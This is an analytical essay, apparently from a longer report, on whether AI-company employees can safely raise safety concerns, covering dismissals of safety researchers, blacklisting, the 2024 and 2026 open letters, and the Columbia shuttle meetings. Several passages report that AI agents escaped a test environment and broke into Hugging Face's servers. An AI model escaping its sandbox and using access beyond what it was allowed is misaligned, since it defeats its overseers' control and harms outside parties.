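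Months later, OpenAI accused him of giving outside researchers a document that contained sensitive information. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. He also said the company told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning.

OpenAI said the concerns Aschenbrenner raised internally "did not lead to his separation" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). If he reported the conversation correctly, the memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned, and OpenAI's statement is hard to defend. But he is the only public source for the conversation, and in *OpenAI #8* the blogger thezvi reminded readers that they had heard only one side.

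Colleagues also described his manner to Goldman. One OpenAI researcher said he was willing to be harsh in meetings and annoy senior people to an alarming degree. A company can dismiss someone for being rude, but managers may find a person ruder when they dislike what he is saying.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) carries a Reuters report on the lawsuit he filed in June 2026. Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. According to the lawsuit, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored that expectation and abruptly fired Kim in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI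 and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The timing is suggestive but weak evidence by itself. If Kim complained as often as he says, almost any dismissal date would have fallen close to one of his complaints.

In the most recent case, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. In July, the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Balesni and Korbak worked on the investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

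Each described a different reason for being dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say which messages it meant. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies the leak. Wang said her offence was opening an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports her saying that she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it.

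OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not published details. Twenty Democrats in the US House later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026).

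### What would show the cause

Raising a concern caused a dismissal if the company would have kept the same person, after the same conduct, had they never raised it. Proof that the person broke a rule doesn't settle this, because the company may forgive other people for breaking it. People who raise concerns also sometimes mishandle documents, so showing that a dismissed person had raised one isn't enough either.

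| Who lost the job | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Gebru | The confidential objections to her paper, and what Google did about other papers that reached reviewers late |
| Aschenbrenner | The written warning, notes from the dismissal meeting, and how OpenAI treated others who shared planning documents |
| Kim | Messages showing when Ba decided to fire him, and whether Ba knew about the presentation |
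| Balesni and Korbak | The messages OpenAI objected to, and the policy in force when they sent them |
| Wang | The log of who opened the executive's email, and her request to the IT department |

The companies hold nearly all of this. They may have decent reasons not to release it, such as protecting a former employee's privacy or preparing for a lawsuit, but withholding it also helps them if the stated reason for a dismissal is false. Kim's case may be the best chance of getting some of it, since a court can order a company to hand over documents.

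Most of these people had also done something riskier than object in a meeting. Gebru wanted to publish, Aschenbrenner bypassed his managers and went to the board, and Balesni and Korbak dealt with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says his memo caused him no trouble while only colleagues and leaders had seen it. Kim, who complained to his supervisor, is the closest match to the engineer in the release meeting, and his is the only account that no company has publicly answered. The cases therefore give the engineer more reason to worry about contacting the board than about questioning a colleague's test.

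### What happened to their careers

Aschenbrenner did not have to look for a job after OpenAI fired him. Two months later, he published a long essay on the future of AI and started a hedge fund. Goldman reports that his early backers included the founders of the payments company Stripe and Nat Friedman, who by 2025 was leading AI products at Meta. The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. It nearly collapsed in July 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026).

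Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute a year after leaving Google. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* notes that her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, also lost her post at Google. Mitchell then joined Hugging Face. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, about nine months after xAI fired him. Balesni, Korbak and Wang lost their jobs two months ago, too recently to show how other employers will treat them.

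None of the four with a longer record was shut out of AI work in general, but none is known to have gone straight to another frontier developer. They may not have wanted to. Gebru had told her colleagues to look for ways to put pressure on Google from outside, and people who think frontier developers are reckless may not apply to them. It is hard to tell from the four's careers whether they chose not to apply or applied and were rejected.

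Izmailov's case is a better test. OpenAI had accused him of leaking, which should worry an employer more than dissent would, yet he later worked at Anthropic. However, there is no public record of him raising a safety concern, so his career shows that an employer may overlook an alleged leak but is weaker evidence of how employers treat dissent.

These people also had unusual options, because newspapers covered their departures and publicity can attract donors, investors and offers from nonprofits. An engineer who loses her job after doubting a safety test would probably not make the news, so she couldn't use the publicity to raise money for an institute. But obscurity could also protect her, since a hiring manager at another company might never learn why she left.

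### Why blacklisting is hard to see

Companies rarely tell an applicant why they turned her down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with the engineer's experience normally has a 20% chance of an offer from each application, and that a reputation for dissent cuts this to 10%. After five independent applications, she would have no offers 33% of the time with a clean reputation (0.8⁵) and 59% of the time with a damaged one (0.9⁵). If she initially saw a 10% chance that her reputation had suffered, five rejections should raise her estimate to only about 17%. Thirty applications would tell her more, but there are fewer than 30 frontier developers to apply to.

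Private references make it harder to trace why a worker was rejected. Her former manager might tell a friend at another company that she was clever but difficult. The friend may never hear about the safety test and may believe he rejected her for her personality. A former colleague described Aschenbrenner to Goldman as "a bit abrasive". That description could put off an employer who would have agreed with his security memo.

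A dismissal can also publicly damage a worker's job prospects. OpenAI told journalists that Balesni, Korbak and Wang had mishandled sensitive information. If true, this gives other companies a sensible reason to hesitate before hiring them, but the accusation may hurt their prospects just as much even if it is false.

Researchers often study discrimination by sending employers pairs of made-up applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and counting the replies. It would be difficult to study blacklisting in AI this way, because few people mention on a CV that they objected to a product launch, and the field is so small that a hiring manager would soon notice that nobody had heard of the applicant.

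Secret hiring agreements are possible in this industry. In 2010 the US Department of Justice settled a case against Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies that had agreed not to approach some of one another's employees. The agreements were meant to keep staff and limit competition and had nothing to do with dissent, but they show that a hiring restriction can last for years without the people it affects knowing about it.

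### How a few dismissals can silence many people

Staff hear about dismissals much more often than about objections that went well. Suppose employees at a large company raise 1,000 serious concerns in a year and the company fires three of them for it. The risk is 0.3% per concern. Everyone hears about the three dismissals, but most people did not attend the meetings where the other 997 concerns were raised without incident. If the engineer has seen seven objections end well, she knows of ten cases, three of which ended in dismissal, and judging by those she would put the risk at 30%. With $1 million in unvested shares, she would estimate her expected loss from speaking up at $300,000, when it is really $3,000.

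These companies don't publish how many employees raise concerns or what happens to those who do, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineer is roughly right or off by a factor of a hundred.

Vague reasons make the effect stronger. If OpenAI had told its staff exactly which message to METR broke which rule, they could avoid similar messages and keep talking to METR. Korbak says even he doesn't know what he did wrong. His former colleagues may decide the only safe course is to say as little as possible to outside researchers. Wang warned them on X that anyone who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why".

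The three wrote in an open letter that the way OpenAI had handled and discussed their dismissals was making employees "afraid to speak". They know the people involved, but they are also in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of its staff. In a memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, one of its research leaders told employees that the company does not fire people for raising concerns, but employees who already distrust the company have little reason to find that reassuring.

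The news may also have affected the Movchan survey. Tech.co reported the survey on 26 October, 25 days after the first report of the OpenAI dismissals. If the agency collected its answers during those weeks, more people than usual may have been thinking about dismissals when they named blacklisting.

A dismissal can also prompt others to speak out. Within two days of Gebru's departure, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review. AI News (2021) reported that David Baker, an engineering director, resigned after 16 years at the company. But signing a letter with 1,400 colleagues is safer than objecting alone in a meeting, so some signers may still have become more careful at work.

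### Whether competition for staff protects dissenters

An industry-wide blacklist is hard to keep up because any one company can gain by hiring a talented researcher the others refuse. AI companies seem willing to hire each other's critics. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team at OpenAI, left in May 2024, said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Todor Markov was also working at Anthropic when he accused Altman of lying to staff about the exit agreements.

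These examples are encouraging, but both involve the same company, Anthropic, and men who had criticised a competitor. Anthropic's interest in someone who criticised OpenAI doesn't show that it would hire someone known for delaying launches. Leike was also a famous researcher, and because he had resigned, no employer had to wonder about a dismissal.

Competition also can't stop each company from deciding on its own to prefer an equally skilled applicant who has never argued with a manager. If three of five frontier developers did that, the engineer could still find work at the other two, but she would have less choice about where to live and less power to negotiate her pay. Survey respondents who said they feared blacklisting may have meant something like this.

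Some people in the field do fear its powerful figures. Several of Goldman's sources would discuss Aschenbrenner only anonymously because they worried about the consequences. By then he had money and influential friends, so criticising him openly could be risky.

The fear of losing a job after serious dissent has some basis, because people have lost jobs in circumstances where retaliation is a plausible explanation. The fear of never working in AI again looks exaggerated, at least for well-known people. It is not known whether dissent makes it harder for an ordinary engineer to get hired at a frontier developer. Researchers could study this by following everyone who left a company's safety teams over several years and comparing how long those who had openly disagreed with the company and those who had left quietly took to find similar work. They would also need to ask where each person had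 applied, to distinguish people whom every frontier developer had rejected from people who no longer wanted to work at one.

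## Open letters by AI company employees, 2024 and 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a way to slow their industry down. A more critical letter in 2024 had attracted 13 signatures, nearly half of them anonymous. Three months after the 2026 letter, Tech.co reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in a meeting. If speaking up feels so risky, why was the 2026 letter so much easier to sign?

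### "Right to Warn", June 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter appeared 12 days after OpenAI began releasing former staff from their promises not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo, who had refused to make that promise, signed the letter.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the 2024 letter, argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems that governments and the public don't, and have little obligation to share it. Employees could warn people, but broad confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help much because they focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

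The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Don't forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

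The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who is unhappy with an internal decision may conclude that the channel has failed. The signatories partly addressed this by agreeing that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

Six of the eight former employees signed by name. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did, and the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The numbers are tiny, but we would expect this pattern if people with a job to lose are more careful. Two former OpenAI employees also signed anonymously, so leaving had apparently not removed all of the risk.

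At least two of the named signatories seem to have been working at frontier developers in 2026. Nanda was still at Google, and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI before signing, appears to be the Daniel M Ziegler who was at Anthropic by then. Their employment, like the careers of Leike and Markov, is mild evidence against an industry-wide blacklist, though Ziegler's would be another case of Anthropic hiring someone who had left OpenAI.

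### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison later reported 1,324.

The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. They warned that this could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. They also said competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

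They wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. The Center for American Progress pointed out that they left the tools for this undefined. One such tool might be a way for the United States and China to check that neither is secretly training a more powerful model.

Several events that summer had made the issue more urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists Anthropic's disclosure on 4 June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, a week before the letter appeared. The letter doesn't mention the break-in, which may have attracted signatures more than it influenced the text.

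When akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously. The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Engineers, recruiters and sales staff signed too.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduced Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of staff who had signed by that evening. The percentages are rough because Trask took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

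| Company | Share who had signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Another 62 signatories on the saved list worked at Meta. Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing, thezvi noted.

Signers gave different reasons in their comments. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

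### How companies and the government responded

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, adds that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. About three quarters of the first day's signatories worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and were therefore publicly agreeing with their employers. Some may not have known this when they signed, but an Anthropic employee who saw Amodei's name on the list could be fairly confident that signing wouldn't get her into trouble.

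The next major warning came from one person. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had also signed the July letter, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had given up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. (The date suggests that Coxon, not Marks, was the researcher who quit about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.)

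Four days later, Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, and that Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed it. Amodei also proposed that companies give outside safety evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026). An outside evaluator with that access might notice a flawed safety test even if nobody in the release meeting mentioned it.

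The US government was much less receptive. According to Fortune (2026), it had just spent two months restricting some frontier models and selectively releasing others, with few clear rules. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. But in mid-September, President Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Congressional leaders said something should be done but had no firm plans yet. By 1 October, the columnist Kate Aronoff had described Trump's position as a pledge to let AI companies do whatever they want.

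Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Many critics of the July letter had made a similar point. Their most common complaint, according to the AI Daily Brief, was that the signatories were asking the government to do something they could do themselves. The signatories answer that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its competitors. That is a good reason for one company not to stop for a year, but a weak reason for an employee not to delay a single launch by a week to rerun a test.

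### Why it is safer to sign together

Each signatory is less likely to be dismissed when more colleagues sign. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company decides to dismiss three randomly chosen employees from among those who signed a letter. If ten signed, each has a 30% chance of losing their job, and someone with $1 million in unvested shares has an expected loss of $300,000. If 330 signed, the number of OpenAI employees on the saved list, the chance is 0.9% and the expected loss is about $9,000. The company would also find it harder to dismiss anyone, because the other signatories might protest or leave.

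Company also protects people's reputations. It is hard to call someone a troublemaker for signing the same statement as the company's chief scientist.

A letter also shows people what their colleagues think. Silent employees often know a few colleagues who agree with them, as Milliken and colleagues found, but people can privately agree for years without knowing how many others do. Several letters were intended to solve this problem by creating common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. This was an explicit aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction published in 2023. Early in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees who opposed government pressure over military AI wrote that an attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google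 and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* to create common knowledge.

The protection that comes from signing with many colleagues covers only the letter itself. Korbak and Wang both signed by name, and OpenAI fired them about two months later. They probably didn't lose their jobs for signing, since OpenAI had endorsed the letter and hundreds of their colleagues had signed it too. But signing with them didn't protect Korbak and Wang in disputes about what they had done individually.

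### Ten people who are waiting for each other

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how people decide to join in something risky. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten employees share a concern. One will speak even if nobody else has, so her threshold is 0. The second will speak once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for the other nine. When the first person speaks, that is enough for the second to speak, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

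If the employee with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others to speak, the first person still speaks but nobody else does. Everyone else now needs to hear from at least two people, and only one has spoken.

The two groups have almost the same average threshold, 4.5 in the first and 4.6 in the second. A manager who saw only the results would probably think the first team was in revolt and the second had one difficult employee. So the number of people who speak up can be a very poor guide to how many are worried.

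An organiser can avoid the problem by collecting signatures privately, so that nobody has to go first in public. She asks each person how many others would have to sign, and publishes the letter only when it meets everyone's condition. All ten people in the second group would then sign, because each would have nine others with them. Anonymous signatures can also help by adding to the total without exposing anyone, though readers find them harder to check.

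People don't give every colleague's signature equal weight. The chief executive's signature may reassure a junior engineer more than fifty from other junior engineers. The number of signatures someone waits for also depends on the subject. An employee who would sign a letter about AI policy after one other person had signed might wait for five before criticising her own team.

Something like this may have happened after Coxon resigned. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. But Hubinger had already signed the July letter, so he may have had a low threshold for speaking out and been willing to say this even if Coxon had stayed. Amodei's essay followed within days, but it was long and detailed,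 so he may have started it before Coxon resigned.

In a release meeting, one person asking where the test questions came from could be enough to get an engineer with a threshold of 1 to speak up. But she may be the only person who has noticed the problem. Her colleagues then have nothing to raise, however brave they are, and she needs a threshold of 0, which means being willing to speak first.

### How many people want to slow down

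Of Movchan's respondents, 72% would support a pause, but only 4% of staff signed the letter. If the same share of the 26,259 people in Trask's count wanted a pause, they would number about 18,900, or roughly 17 for each person who signed on the first day.

Fear could explain some of this gap, but there are simpler explanations. Many employees may not have heard about the letter on the day it appeared. Some people who want a pause may have refused to sign because the letter was too mild. The Movchan respondents may also hold different views from staff at frontier developers.

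Surveys of AI researchers give another comparison, but each asked a different group a different question.

| Source | Date | Who took part | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | To support developing tools that could slow AI later | 1,134 signatures on the first day |
| Movchan Agency | Reported October 2026 | AI workers, number unknown | Whether they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability | 72% would |
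| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals | What speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity | About 35% chose slower than the current speed, 38% faster |
| Survey linked to University College London | Published 2025 | Nearly 4,000 AI researchers | To describe their concerns about AI | Most were more concerned about everyday problems than apocalyptic ones |

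AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, told the researchers it surveyed to assume that any change in the speed of progress would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about falling behind a competitor. Even then, only about a third wanted slower progress, which makes the Movchan figure look high. However, the researchers answered almost three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and some have probably changed their minds. Many also worked at universities and may know less than company staff about what the newest models can do.

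The University College London survey that Responsible AI UK described did not measure support for a slowdown. A researcher who worries mainly about criminal misuse could sign *Pacing the Frontier* to give the police and security companies time to catch up. She could also think that a pause would do nothing to stop criminals from using existing models.

Only the letter required people at known companies to do something, and even there about a quarter withheld their names from the public list.

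### Is the fear exaggerated?

On the first day, 867 people signed the 2026 letter's statement that their industry might lose control of its own technology. There is no public record of anyone losing a job for signing it, so AI workers may have less to fear than they told Movchan.

It is also possible that people speak only when they have company, especially from above. Three facts support this:

- In 2024, with no company behind the letter, four of the five current employees who signed were anonymous. In 2026, with two companies behind it, 24% of all signatories were.
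- A larger share of staff signed at Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was on the list, than at Google DeepMind, where it wasn't.
- Coxon criticised his employer alone and by name only as he was leaving.

Each of these has another possible explanation. The requests in the 2024 letter were more hostile to employers, so fewer people may have agreed with them. Anthropic may attract people who worry about AI and would be more likely to sign wherever they worked. Coxon may have resigned because he thought the company could not be fixed, not because he was afraid to criticise it from inside. Hubinger is a clear exception, since he publicly agreed with Coxon and kept working at Anthropic.

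The second explanation still fits the evidence better. Without fear, it is hard to explain why 267 people signed anonymously when their own chief executive or chief scientist had often signed the same letter. Some may have wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse, but probably not all of them. The letter is therefore consistent with AI workers' fears being real, but it also shows that many will speak publicly when their leaders make it safe, which is encouraging for companies that want to hear from them.

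The letter's wording probably mattered as much as the company of other signatories. thezvi argued that the letter went about as far as it could while still attracting so many important signatories, and praised it for avoiding words like "pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, accused it of playing down the danger of extinction. If both are right, a group can gain support by saying less, and so faces the same temptation as the engineer who softens her doubt before telling her manager.

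### National policy and a colleague's test

*Pacing the Frontier* doesn't single out any company, product or person for blame. Signing it doesn't embarrass a colleague, contradict a manager or delay a launch. If the government did what the signatories asked, the burden would fall on every frontier developer, so no employer would be at a disadvantage to its competitors.

Unlike the open letters, the engineer's doubt about the safety test concerns the work of someone in the room. A delay would set back only her own company, and her manager might have to explain it. She probably can't find hundreds of people to sign with her, because only a few know how the test works, and many of the details are confidential.

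An employee could sign the letter and stay silent in a release meeting the same day without contradicting herself. She would be among both the 1,134 people who spoke publicly about the dangers of AI and the 82% who had kept a concern to themselves.

An engineer might also refuse to sign because she thinks a national slowdown is a terrible idea, yet tell the head of product that the test is worthless. She is more useful to the people who will use that model than a colleague who signs but says nothing about the test. A company will learn little about whether its staff can speak freely by counting how many signed an open letter, particularly if its chief executive signed first.

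## The Columbia shuttle meetings of January 2003

Organisations rarely publish what people said in meetings, so it is hard to show that silence in a meeting has harmed anyone. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is an exception, because investigators obtained the emails, logs and meeting transcripts and published many of them.

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 500 miles per hour. It made a hole in the heat-resistant panels along the wing's front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air flowed in through the hole and melted the wing's structure, and all seven astronauts died.

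### Sixteen days in orbit

Analysts at NASA saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Their leader asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts this as the first of three requests.

Over the weekend, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater. It predicted a gouge deeper than the wing's protective tiles. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests. But those tests used debris of three cubic inches or less, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger.

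On 21 January, a team of engineers assessing the strike agreed that they needed pictures. Their co-chair, the NASA structural engineer Rodney Rocha, emailed engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. A manager at another contractor phoned Lambert Austin, a NASA manager, with a similar request, and Austin called the military that day to ask what getting pictures would involve. The next morning, Hale asked the military to start preparing.

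Linda Ham chaired the mission management team, which oversaw the flight. She phoned several managers to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them had one. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she hadn't known that the engineers assessing the strike wanted pictures, but the Board points out that she never asked them.

Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He had intended to send it to ten people in shuttle management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger*, but he printed it and showed it to a colleague instead. According to a handwritten note on the draft, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Draft email from Rodney Rocha regarding possible damage to Columbia* (2003), he also discussed it with his division's management. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted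 to jump the chain of command. Not doing so is one of the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson describe.

On 23 January, a flight director asked the shuttle managers for the pictures again, and they refused again. Accounts differ on Rocha's part in this. The Board reports that he turned down a colleague's offer to pursue the pictures because he thought managers would refuse without new data, and that she raised his concern anyway. Rocha (2011), in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, says he asked for this second attempt.

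The engineers presented their analysis early on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the flight. So many people came that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later, McCormack summarised it for the mission management team. Ham asked whether there were any questions, and none of the engineers who wanted pictures spoke, including Rocha, who was there. He later explained to ABC News, "I just couldn't do it," as quoted in a talk on psychological safety from HSTalks.

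Two days later, Rocha accepted the finished analysis and wrote to his managers that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The other engineers agreed when a manager asked them, although most still wanted pictures. They had failed to get across that nobody could be sure the crew was safe without looking at the wing, but they were not hiding a belief that the crew would die.

### What made it hard to object

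Ham had told the team on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. On 24 January, about 25 minutes before the team discussed the analysis, another manager mentioned that he had assured the crew there were no concerns. During the discussion, Ham asked McCormack whether the damage would only mean replacing tiles after landing. The Board heard a noticeable "rush" to this conclusion on the tapes. Anyone who disagreed would have had to contradict the chair in front of everyone.

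Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if it classed the foam as a serious problem. That gave her a reason to hope the damage was minor, though a trusted expert also told her it was.

Managers would ask for pictures only if the engineers could show a "mandatory" need for them, but the engineers couldn't show how bad the damage was without pictures. They had to prove that the flight was unsafe, although NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe. An AI engineer who can't get a safety test rerun without first proving there is a problem would be in the same position.

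People's status affected how much their opinions counted. Calvin Schomburg, an expert on the shuttle's tiles with close connections to its managers, told them that any damage would be minor. He wasn't an expert on the panels along the wing's front edge, which were made of a different material, but nobody questioned him. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, who had much less influence, worried that the shuttle might land with two flat tyres. They arranged simulations outside working hours and shared the worst results with only a few people. According to the Board, when journalists asked the engineers why they hadn't told the shuttle managers, they replied that people "need to stick to their expertise".

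Some engineers also feared how others would react. Members of the team assessing the strike told investigators that people who raised contrary views risked ridicule from colleagues and managers. *Mission out of Control* (2024), a set of slides on a NASA alumni site, states that an engineering manager refused to pass on Rocha's request because he did not want to be a "Chicken Little". The slides appeared two decades later, so they are weak evidence of what he said. Still, the worry resembles the fear of being called a complainer that Milliken and colleagues found in their interviews.

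The warning also got shorter as it moved up the organisation:

| Where the strike was described | What it said |
|---|---|
| The engineers' analysis | Crater predicts damage deeper than the tiles, but may not work for debris this large |
| A slide in their 40-minute briefing | The heading says the test data indicate "conservatism"; the size problem is at the bottom |
| McCormack's three-minute summary | Possibly significant tile damage and a lot of uncertainty, but no sign of a burn-through |
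| The log entry afterwards | Apparently no safety-of-flight issue |
| The official minutes of the meeting | Nothing |

The Board concluded that the uncertainties were lost when McCormack condensed the briefing. This is slightly unfair to him, since the transcript shows he mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". But he didn't explain that the engineers had used Crater on debris hundreds of times larger than anything in its tests, and nobody asked him what he was uncertain about.

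### Did silence cost the crew their lives?

Silence led to the crew's deaths only if people withheld important information, speaking up would have changed the managers' decision, and a different decision would have saved the crew.

People did withhold some information, but much of the failure came from managers who didn't act on what they heard or ask for more. Rocha didn't send his email, and the engineers dropped a slide about the pictures from their briefing. They never fully explained their assumptions to the managers, and the briefings did not cover damage to the panels on the wing's front edge, where the fatal hole was. But engineers had asked for pictures three times, and hundreds of people had received a video of the strike.

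The evidence is mixed on whether speaking up would have changed the decision. On 22 January, Ham asked by email whether she could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Austin, who had called the military the day before, replied "NO" and explained that a foam strike could be catastrophic. Ham still didn't ask for pictures. If a senior colleague's direct answer didn't change her decision, an objection from Rocha might not have either.

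Ham had stopped the request after failing to find anyone who needed the pictures. If Rocha had said at the 24 January meeting that his team needed them, she would have had to find another reason to refuse. On 29 January, a senior NASA official accepted an offer of pictures, but only as a low priority, because the mission management team had already decided that the strike was not a safety issue, and nobody took any. An objection at the meeting might have made the later request more urgent.

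**A different decision could have saved the crew.** At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had known about the hole. In NASA's scenario, the military's pictures are inconclusive, so astronauts inspect the wing on a spacewalk on 20 January and find the damage. The crew rests more so that the canisters that remove carbon dioxide from the air last until 15 February. Staff work around the clock to prepare another shuttle, Atlantis, which was due to launch on 1 March. Atlantis could have been ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, leaving five days to reach Columbia and transfer the crew.

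NASA called this rescue challenging but feasible. It would have required a flawless countdown, and the same kind of foam could have hit Atlantis. Alternatively, the astronauts could have filled the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of water that would freeze in place. NASA rated this "high risk" because it couldn't verify that the repair would survive re-entry.

The rescue was possible only if managers were certain about the damage before 22 January, so silence before that date looks more important than silence after it.

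| Date | What happened | In time for a rescue? |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2002 | Ham and her boss did not question the case for flying despite foam loss | Yes, and NASA might have postponed Columbia's flight |
| 17 January | The film analysts asked for pictures | Yes |
| 19 January | Rocha asked whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer | Yes |
| 21 January | Rocha's team asked for pictures | Only if someone had confirmed the damage that day |
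| 22 January | Rocha did not send his email | Probably not |
| 24 January | Nobody objected in the meeting | Probably not |

If someone had objected on 24 January and astronauts had inspected the wing the next day, they would have found the hole five days later than in NASA's scenario, using up the whole five-day margin. The crew would also have started saving their canisters later. The repair would still have been possible, but much less likely to succeed.

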